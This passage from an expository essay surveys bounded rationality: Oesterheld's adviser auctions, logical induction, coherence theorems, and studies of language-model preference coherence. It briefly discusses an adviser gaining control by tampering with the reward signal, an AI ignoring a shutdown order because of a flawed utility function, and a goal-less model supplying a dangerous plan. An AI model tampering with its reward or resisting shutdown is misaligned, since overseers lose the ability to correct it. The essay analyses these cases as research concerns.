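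The second concerns any adviser that keeps promising more than the agent expects. The agent must keep testing such an adviser by doing what it recommends. It may keep rejecting the adviser only if the total gap between the rewards promised and the rewards received in those tests grows without limit.

An agent could meet the first condition by always taking the worst option and expecting little, but the second condition rules this out. An adviser that always recommends the 60 cents and promises 0.6 never falls short, so the agent can't go on expecting less than 0.6. Since the agent doesn't overestimate its earnings, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average.

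An agent that ignores the promises and follows whichever adviser has brought the highest rewards can choose the worse adviser. Suppose the options are worth 0.2 and 0.4 on poor days and 0.6 and 0.9 on good days. One adviser always picks the larger number. Another picks 0.4 on poor days and 0.6 on good days. If the agent happens to test the first adviser on poor days and the second on good days, the second looks better, by 0.6 to 0.4. Promises correct for this because the first adviser promises 0.4 on a poor day and 0.9 on a good one, and delivers both.

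### Three days of bidding

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction every day:

1. Each adviser bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every adviser gets an allowance, which shrinks over time.

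Suppose the angler has two human advisers. Ada recommends the river and promises that it will fill 0.9 of her basket, but it always fills only 0.2. Ben recommends the lake and promises 0.6, which is accurate. Each adviser starts with 1 unit of money and gets an allowance of 0.12/*n* at the end of day *n*.

| Day | Ada's money | Ada's bid | Ben's money | Ben's bid | Where the angler goes | Reward |
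|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | River | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.60 | Lake | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.60 | Lake | 0.60 |

Ada loses 0.70 on the first day and can no longer afford to bid what she promises. Her allowance lets her outbid Ben again on day 8, and she loses most of her money again. She next wins on day 211, and then at around day 5,900. The angler loses 0.4 of a basket on each of these trips, but they become so rare that her average reward approaches 0.6.

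Taking the highest bid favours advisers who promise too much, just as taking the highest estimate favours overestimates in the optimiser's curse. But here, whenever the angler gets less than she expected, the winning adviser loses the difference. No adviser's money can fall below zero, so her total overestimate cannot exceed the money she has handed out. The allowance shrinks towards zero, so her average overestimate does too.

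### What the auction guarantees

Holding the auction takes little more computation than running the advisers, because the agent only has to find the highest bid and update some balances. If every adviser works within some time limit, the agent needs that much time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as its designer likes.

However, the agent can't run within the limit set on its advisers. If it could, some adviser in the pool could work out what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that adviser, which would violate the second condition. So the agent is missing from its own pool, much as AIXI is missing from its own list of worlds. This is less of a problem here, because the guarantees don't require any adviser to have a true model of the world.

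If an adviser in the pool can always pick out an option that yields at least some known reward, the agent's average reward is guaranteed to eventually be at least that amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove something similar for options that only look random to the agent. Suppose the agent can either bet on a new distant digit of π each day or take a sure sum that varies. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the sure sum is below 0.5 and to take the sum when it is above, though it may choose badly for a long time first.

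### Prices for unproved statements

The auction grew out of an earlier market in beliefs instead of actions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes *logical induction*, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability. Every day a theorem prover settles more statements, and traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell shares. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk.

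Suppose a share pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7, and a reasoner prices such shares at 15 cents for digit after digit. A trader could sell the reasoner one share for each digit and make an average of five cents per share, so a logical inductor has to learn to price them at about 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues state that a computable logical inductor exists, that its price for each statement converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

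Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how such prices can supplement proofs. FairBot is a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which is also behind the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. But if FairBot has limited time and meets an unfamiliar program, it may find no proof and have no other basis for deciding. A logical inductor could still put a price on "my opponent will cooperate" before any proof is found.

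Logical inductors can also test new ideas with little risk. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Caspar Oesterheld points out that a market can give an unproven trader a tiny budget, so its bets hardly move the prices. Someone choosing actions can't test advice this way. You can find out whether a forecaster was right without acting on his forecast, but you can't learn whether exercising more would have helped unless you do it.

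However, logical induction does not specify how to act on the beliefs it produces. The known method is also extremely slow, because each day it has to find prices that balance all the trades. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the method, presents it as a first step towards a model of rational behaviour.

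An agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected reward at the market's prices can fail in the five-and-ten problem. A rich trader can bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10 bill. The agent trusts the resulting price and takes the $5, so the bet is called off and the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet every day.

### Five dollars or ten, every day

In the adviser auction, an adviser makes a promise only about the option it recommends, and pays if the promise turns out to be too high. So nobody can influence the agent with a claim about a bill the agent does not take.

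Suppose one adviser has plenty of money, recommends the $5 bill and promises $5. A second recommends the $10 bill and promises $10, but it starts with nothing and gets an allowance of $2/*n* at the end of day *n*. For seven days the agent takes the $5 bill. On the eighth day the second adviser has $5.19, bids all of it and wins, even though the first adviser has never broken a promise. The agent takes the $10 bill and the second adviser receives $10. From the ninth day it can afford to bid the full $10, so it wins every day and breaks even.

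The spurious proof in the original problem works only if the agent never takes the $10. An agent that meets the second condition can't keep avoiding the $10, because it has to test the adviser that recommends taking it. The agent then finds out what the option yields by trying it rather than by proving it. It still doesn't know what would have happened if it had taken the $10 on the first seven days, but it doesn't need to know that to learn which choice is better.

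The same approach works on a problem that no perfect reasoner can solve consistently. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option that day, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would take the first option would see that the second was worth 1 and switch, but if it knew it would switch, the second would be worth 0. In the auction, an adviser who recommends the second option and promises more than 0.5 loses money every time it wins. The agent therefore learns to take the 0.5, and the share of days on which it doesn't shrinks toward zero.

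The would-be security guard learned that theft pays from random experiments, which her interviewer could not foresee. In the auction, tests follow a fixed rule, so an interviewer who could run the guard's program would foresee them, and the adviser who recommended theft would lose its money. An interviewer who only judged her general character might still miss a rare test, so that adviser could do well until theft became a habit.

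### When two learners meet

The usual standard for learning from advisers is *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best adviser would have earned if the rewards on offer had been the same. Oesterheld objects that the rewards may depend on the agent. In one of his examples, someone who can predict an agent puts $1 million in each of two boxes for every percentage point of probability that the agent will take the left box, then adds $1 to the right box. An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million but has a regret of $1, whereas an agent that minimises regret learns to take the right box and gets $1.

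By contrast, an agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' standard learns to go left. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because an adviser who promises the larger sum for that choice always keeps the promise. Causal decision theorists would still object to taking one box.

Two such agents can also learn to cooperate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose each agent expects 2.5, and they cooperate on 95 per cent of days, so each averages at least 2.85. On the remaining days, one agent tests advisers that promise more than 2.5 while the other defects. An adviser that recommends defecting and promises 5, the reward for defecting alone, gets only 1 in these tests because the other agent also defects, so both agents may keep rejecting it.

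Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents of this kind can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, which here is 1. These agents care only about the current round, so the result doesn't rely on fear of later retaliation, as the usual theorems about repeated games do. It shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely, since the agents in the proof coordinate their tests and the theorem also allows pairs that defect almost all the time. Oesterheld is more worried about games with many possible outcomes of this sort, where nothing indicates which one the players should aim for.

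### The cost of finding out

These guarantees all concern the long run, which can be very long. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example schedule, adviser number *i* gets 1/(*ni*²) on day *n*, so the tenth adviser needs about 6 × 10^25 days to save enough for a bid of 0.6. If the allowance shrank with the square root of *n* instead, this would take about 950 days, but by then the advisers would have received about eight times as much money to waste on bad advice. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program would have no such learning period, but somebody has to find that program first, whereas designers already know how to build the auction.

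The agent also sometimes has to follow terrible advice. If an adviser keeps promising a reward of 1 for eating an unknown mushroom, and the agent expects less than 1 from everything else, it must eventually eat the mushroom. Adjusting the allowance can only delay this, because the second condition requires the agent to test the promise. A designer who wants to prevent fatal experiments has to know which options are fatal and remove them beforehand.

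The standard doesn't determine any single decision, either, so an agent that takes the bet on π the first time it sees one hasn't violated it. In practice, an agent facing a new kind of decision could listen to advisers that have done well on other kinds, since they all bid in the same auction. But an adviser can earn money on easy problems and spend it bidding on hard ones that it doesn't understand.

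The agent also has no guarantee of finding a good option that none of its advisers can recognise. It judges advisers only by the rewards they bring, so an adviser that found a way to tamper with the reward signal would deliver every reward it promised and come to control the agent.

### Bidding for a whole plan

An agent that cares only about today's reward can't plan. The simplest way to let it plan is to have advisers bid for whole policies, but each test then takes as long as carrying out the policy. Oesterheld also suggests letting advisers bid on each action according to the total discounted reward that will follow, and paying the winner gradually. The winner's reward would then depend on what later winners do.

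*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes how this can go wrong. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day and a reward the day after, 15 for heads and 5 for tails. The reward is worth 10 on average, so a sensible adviser would pay up to 10 for the right to it. But suppose the rules force the adviser to sell that right to anyone who offers more than it paid. A second adviser can wait for the toss, then offer slightly more than 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The first adviser then receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of about 7.5, so it will bid no more than that. The agent would therefore choose a different action with a certain reward of 8. But without forced sales, a rich adviser could cheaply buy control of long stretches of the future and keep better advisers out.

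Competition would fix this example. If two advisers were waiting for the toss, they would bid the price up towards 15 after heads, and the first adviser would again get 10 on average. Earlier market designs already work roughly like this, including John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a version in which each winner pays the previous one for control, acts, collects any reward and sells control to the next. Once prices settle, an adviser has reason to bid what the current situation is worth, including what later advisers will pay. A chain of simple advisers could then carry out a long plan that none of them knows in full. Other researchers have proved that such a market yields the best overall policy in equilibrium, but the advisers still have to reach that equilibrium.

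Each of these advisers has to value the whole state of the world, even if it only knows about one part. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose dividing the world into goods, so that an adviser who knows about iron ore can bid on iron ore alone. This requires finding prices at which the bids for all the goods are compatible. They note that finding such prices is often intractable, and they assume that some effective method exists.

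## Do capable agents end up acting as if they compared all plans?

A market of simple advisers could, once its prices settle, choose as a single maximiser would, even though no adviser compares whole plans. Defenders of the all-plans maximiser think that capable agents in general also come to act much like one. In their view, it hardly matters that nobody can run the formula, because the model predicts what agents will do, however they decide. They argue that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, that an agent far from the maximum loses to its rivals, and that agents approach the ideal as their resources grow.

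### Three dollars for nothing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences and derived utilities from them. Their agent chooses between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known odds, and its preferences meet four conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against the same four:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
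- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which it prefers.

An agent meets all four exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \geq \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the chances that L and M give to outcome *xᵢ*.

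An agent that breaks transitivity can lose money. Suppose the angler prefers a permit for the north lake to one for the south lake, a south permit to a river permit, and a river permit to a north permit, and will pay a dollar for any swap she likes. She holds a north permit. A dealer charges her a dollar to swap it for a river permit, another dollar to swap that for a south permit, and a third to swap that for a north permit. She likes every trade but ends with the permit she started with and three dollars less. This series of trades is called a *money pump*. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted money from language models with money pumps and with *Dutch books*, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss.

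The angler can escape this pump by looking ahead, if she knows that the three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading. She sees that she would accept the last trade, so taking the south permit would mean going back to the north one. She prefers the river permit to the north one, so she refuses the second trade. She has then paid one dollar for a permit she prefers to her first. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead, but these need further assumptions. She also can't learn from the pump which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three breaks the circle, and each reversal puts a different permit at the top.

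People in AI safety often go further than the theorem and claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than others it could have followed. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, people have cited theorems for this claim for about fifteen years, but no theorem establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume their conditions rather than deriving them from the danger of losing money.

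Completeness is the easiest condition to do without. Suppose the angler can't rank a week at the lake against a week on the river, and adding a free lunch to the lake week doesn't settle it. (If she were indifferent, the lunch would make her prefer the lake.) She might swap the lake with lunch for the river, then the river for the lake without lunch, and so lose the lunch for nothing. But she can avoid this, even though her preferences remain incomplete, by refusing any trade that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up.

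### Any behaviour maximises something

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes a more general objection from Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety. He argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so learning that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't tell us that it has goals.

A robot that only twitches always maximizes its utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one its program would have produced, and 0 to every other history. The angler can be counted as coherent in the same way, since she might value having gone round the circle of permits more than three dollars. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could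 have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

The *Comment* grants that the argument is sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The trick depends on letting utility attach to whole histories, including actions. If the angler cares only about which permit she holds and how much money she has, going round the circle can't be her best option. So the theorem constrains behavior only with a further premise about what the agent cares about. Defenders have reasons to accept that premise for the agents that worry them. People often train AI systems by grading results, and a system that runs in circles gets poor grades. Animals that waste their energy leave fewer offspring. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends roughly this conclusion, that there is a pressure towards goals but no logical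 guarantee of them. That seems right, but the pressure comes from how people and nature select agents, and the theorem only describes where that pressure might lead.

Even where the premise holds, the theorem does not specify how the agent chooses, and neither do Savage's axioms. A ranking of 500 outcomes involves 124,750 pairwise choices. If those choices are consistent, 500 numbers can summarise them, but the agent may have no such numbers inside it.

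Whether a bounded agent can satisfy the axioms depends on what it has to rank. An agent that is indifferent between everything satisfies all four axioms without any computation, and an agent facing ten outcomes with stated odds can satisfy them by storing ten numbers and taking averages. Satisfying them becomes hard when the options are policies and the agent cares about their results. If the angler's choices among policies always agreed with a utility function that counts fish, she would find the best policy in every planning problem, and hardly any theorist expects a fast method for that. She would also have to value Lipman's bet on a 500-digit number as if she already knew whether it was prime.

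A bounded agent can aim for a weaker standard than full coherence: that no rival with similar computing power can find a way to drain its money. Logical inductors meet a standard of this kind for bets on mathematics. This standard also suggests a sensible version of the prediction that capable agents will act as if they compared all plans. An agent much more capable than people can presumably spot any inconsistency that they can, and will remove it if that is worth the trouble. The agent would then look coherent to us, even if it still had inconsistencies that we couldn't spot.

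### What it takes to win a fair fight

In the discussion of Turner and Baker's essay, Wei Dai gave a practical reason not to dismiss argmax. Dai argued that an AI that doesn't at least do its best to approximate argmax will lose a fair fight against one that does, such as economic competition from equal starting points. Turner replied that this was exactly backwards, because argmax wastes computation on searching every input, including those that fool the evaluator, and then on defending the evaluator against what the search finds.

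A small calculation shows why they could disagree. Suppose several firms each have time for 1,000 readings, and each reading estimates the value of one plan with some error. A firm can read many plans once, or read fewer plans several times and average the results. It then carries out the plan with the highest score. Assume that the plans' true values and the errors in single readings are standard normal, and that the errors are independent.

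| Plans compared | Readings of each plan | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.48 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.53 |

Three firms beat the one that compares the most plans, and every other firm beats the one that compares only ten. Careful reading would be less useful if every reading of a plan contained the same mistake, because averaging the readings wouldn't remove it.

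All five firms pick the highest score on their lists, so Wei Dai could say that they all approximate argmax. If "approximate" means getting results close to the best possible, his claim is almost a tautology, because better results win the competition. If it means comparing as many plans as possible, the table is a counterexample. A testable claim would be that, given the same hardware, time limit and kind of contest, programs that spend more of their effort generating and scoring plans beat programs that spend it learning what to suggest and how to score it. The evidence from chess is mixed. AlphaZero depends heavily on its search, but it beat a version of Stockfish that searched far more, though the two ran on different hardware.

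Another participant objected that argmax is useless for real planning, because an agent that picks the top score among very uncertain estimates is mostly selecting noise. He preferred something closer to softmax. Wei Dai asked how that would change the cases people worry about. If an AI with a flawed utility function expects far more utility from ignoring a shutdown order than from obeying it, a softmax agent will also ignore the order almost every time. So two agents can use different methods of choosing and still agree on the choices with the largest stakes. That is the sense of "approximate" that matters most for safety, but it doesn't imply that such an agent would win a fair fight.

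Veedrac, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that the danger of strong optimisation lies in the plans it finds, whoever carries them out. In Veedrac's example, a user asks a language model that has no goals and only answers questions how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model answers with a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then does it. Together, the model and the program pursue paperclips, although neither was built as an agent. If the argument is right, Shah's twitching robot is less reassuring than it looks, because a system without goals can still supply plans to people or programs that have them. The danger depends on where the plans come from. A model that suggests only what people would plausibly suggest will seldom produce such an effective plan, but a tool that returns the highest scorer among all plans would be just as dangerous if a person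 carried them out.

### Closer to the ideal, and worse off

Some defenders of the model concede that no agent will ever reach the maximum. They compare the model to frictionless motion, which describes no real puck exactly but becomes more accurate as the ice gets smoother. An agent with more time and memory can look further ahead, consider more plans and catch more of its own inconsistencies. On this view, the ideal predicts the direction in which agents will change, even if it describes none of them today.

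Economists have a standard warning about arguments like this, called the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

Suppose a nearby lake gives the angler five fish for certain, while a distant one gives either ten or none. She thinks the chance of ten is 60 per cent, but it is really 40 per cent. She also habitually values any uncertain catch at a fifth less than its expected size. She therefore values the distant lake at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 fish, chooses the nearby one and catches five. Her habit violates the independence axiom, because her choice would reverse if a storm had an even chance of cancelling whichever trip she chose. Both catches would then be uncertain, and she would value the nearby lake at 2.0 fish and the distant one at 2.4. Without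 the habit, but with the same false belief, she would satisfy the axioms, choose the distant lake and catch four fish on average instead of five.

Bounded agents have many flaws that offset each other in this way. A short search protects an agent from a faulty evaluator, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem does better when it has too little time to find the spurious proof. We can predict that agents will improve as they approach the model only if we assume that their search, evaluators and beliefs get better more or less together. Designers may manage that, since they can test a whole agent and reject changes that hurt it. But an agent that only gets a faster computer may do worse, because its search improves while its evaluator and beliefs keep their flaws.

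### Are more capable models more coherent?

Researchers can test the predicted trend directly in language models by asking weak and strong models the same questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. The rate fell steeply with scale and was below 1 per cent in the largest models. In larger models, the value given to a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes.

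Larger models moved away from the textbook in another respect. When they chose between money now and more money later, their choices increasingly fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, which people also show and under which a reward loses value quickly at first and slowly afterwards. For example, an agent that divides a sum by one plus the number of years it must wait prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next year, which it values at $750. If both payments are ten years further away, it prefers the $1,500, which it values at $125 against $91 for the $1,000. As the payments get closer, it will switch back to the $1,000. If it started with a claim to the $1,000, a dealer could charge it to swap that for the $1,500 and later charge it again to swap back.

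Mazeika and colleagues only asked the models what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, cycles were again rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). The evidence is weaker for work tasks from a range of occupations. Some weak models mostly chose whichever option came in a certain position, and without the most biased models the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a model whose preferences depend on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. This is a fair reply if the preferences are supposed to be about the tasks, but a model that always takes the first option has consistent preferences about positions, which is another example of Shah's point.

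Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, similarly distinguish being coherent about the economic content of options from being unaffected by features that make no economic difference. They found that models were coherent about economic content, and in that respect behaved like textbook rational agents. An all-plans maximiser that cared only about economic content would also be unaffected by the other features. A low rate of cycles is also weak evidence that an agent compares all plans. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found transitive choices in people and other animals, after allowing for some randomness. Nobody supposes that those animals compare all plans.

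Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever makes it desirable and three with more. They then compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements. A model passes a comparison if a better version never wins less often than a worse one. The results for three sizes of one model, GPT-5.4, show no steady gain from size:

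| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Giving models more time to reason helped more than using larger models. *Revealed Rationality* describes a similar pattern in tests of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, where violations were widespread but became much rarer when models reasoned for longer. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare the versions of a statement directly, nearly every model ordered them correctly well over 90 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding which version is better.

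However, a model also passes the test if it always picks the same statement, whichever version it sees. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 per cent, but its preferences hardly changed from version to version, and it had the fewest comparisons with a clear upward trend. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models becoming more likely to pick the same statement regardless of the version.

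Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split the error into *bias*, which is the same each time, and *variance*, which changes. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even between long and short attempts at the same question. With larger models, variance's share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Giving models a bigger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance's share in most cases, so these results don't contradict those of Ajayi and colleagues.

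A larger model can be less erratic than a smaller one even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. If the smaller model's error consists of 50 units of bias and 50 of variance, and the larger model's consists of 5 and 15, variance rises from 50 to 75 per cent of the error but falls by more than two thirds in absolute terms. The larger model is closer to the ideal in both bias and variance, and its remaining mistakes look less like the pursuit of some other goal.

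Most of these tests give the model two options, but an agent that chose the best of all plans would also have to come up with the options itself. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. They checked whether the model named the option that its own earlier choices ranked highest. The share of such answers rose with capability and passed 60 per cent in the largest models. But naming a favourite painting takes no planning, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model chooses among plans in the same way.
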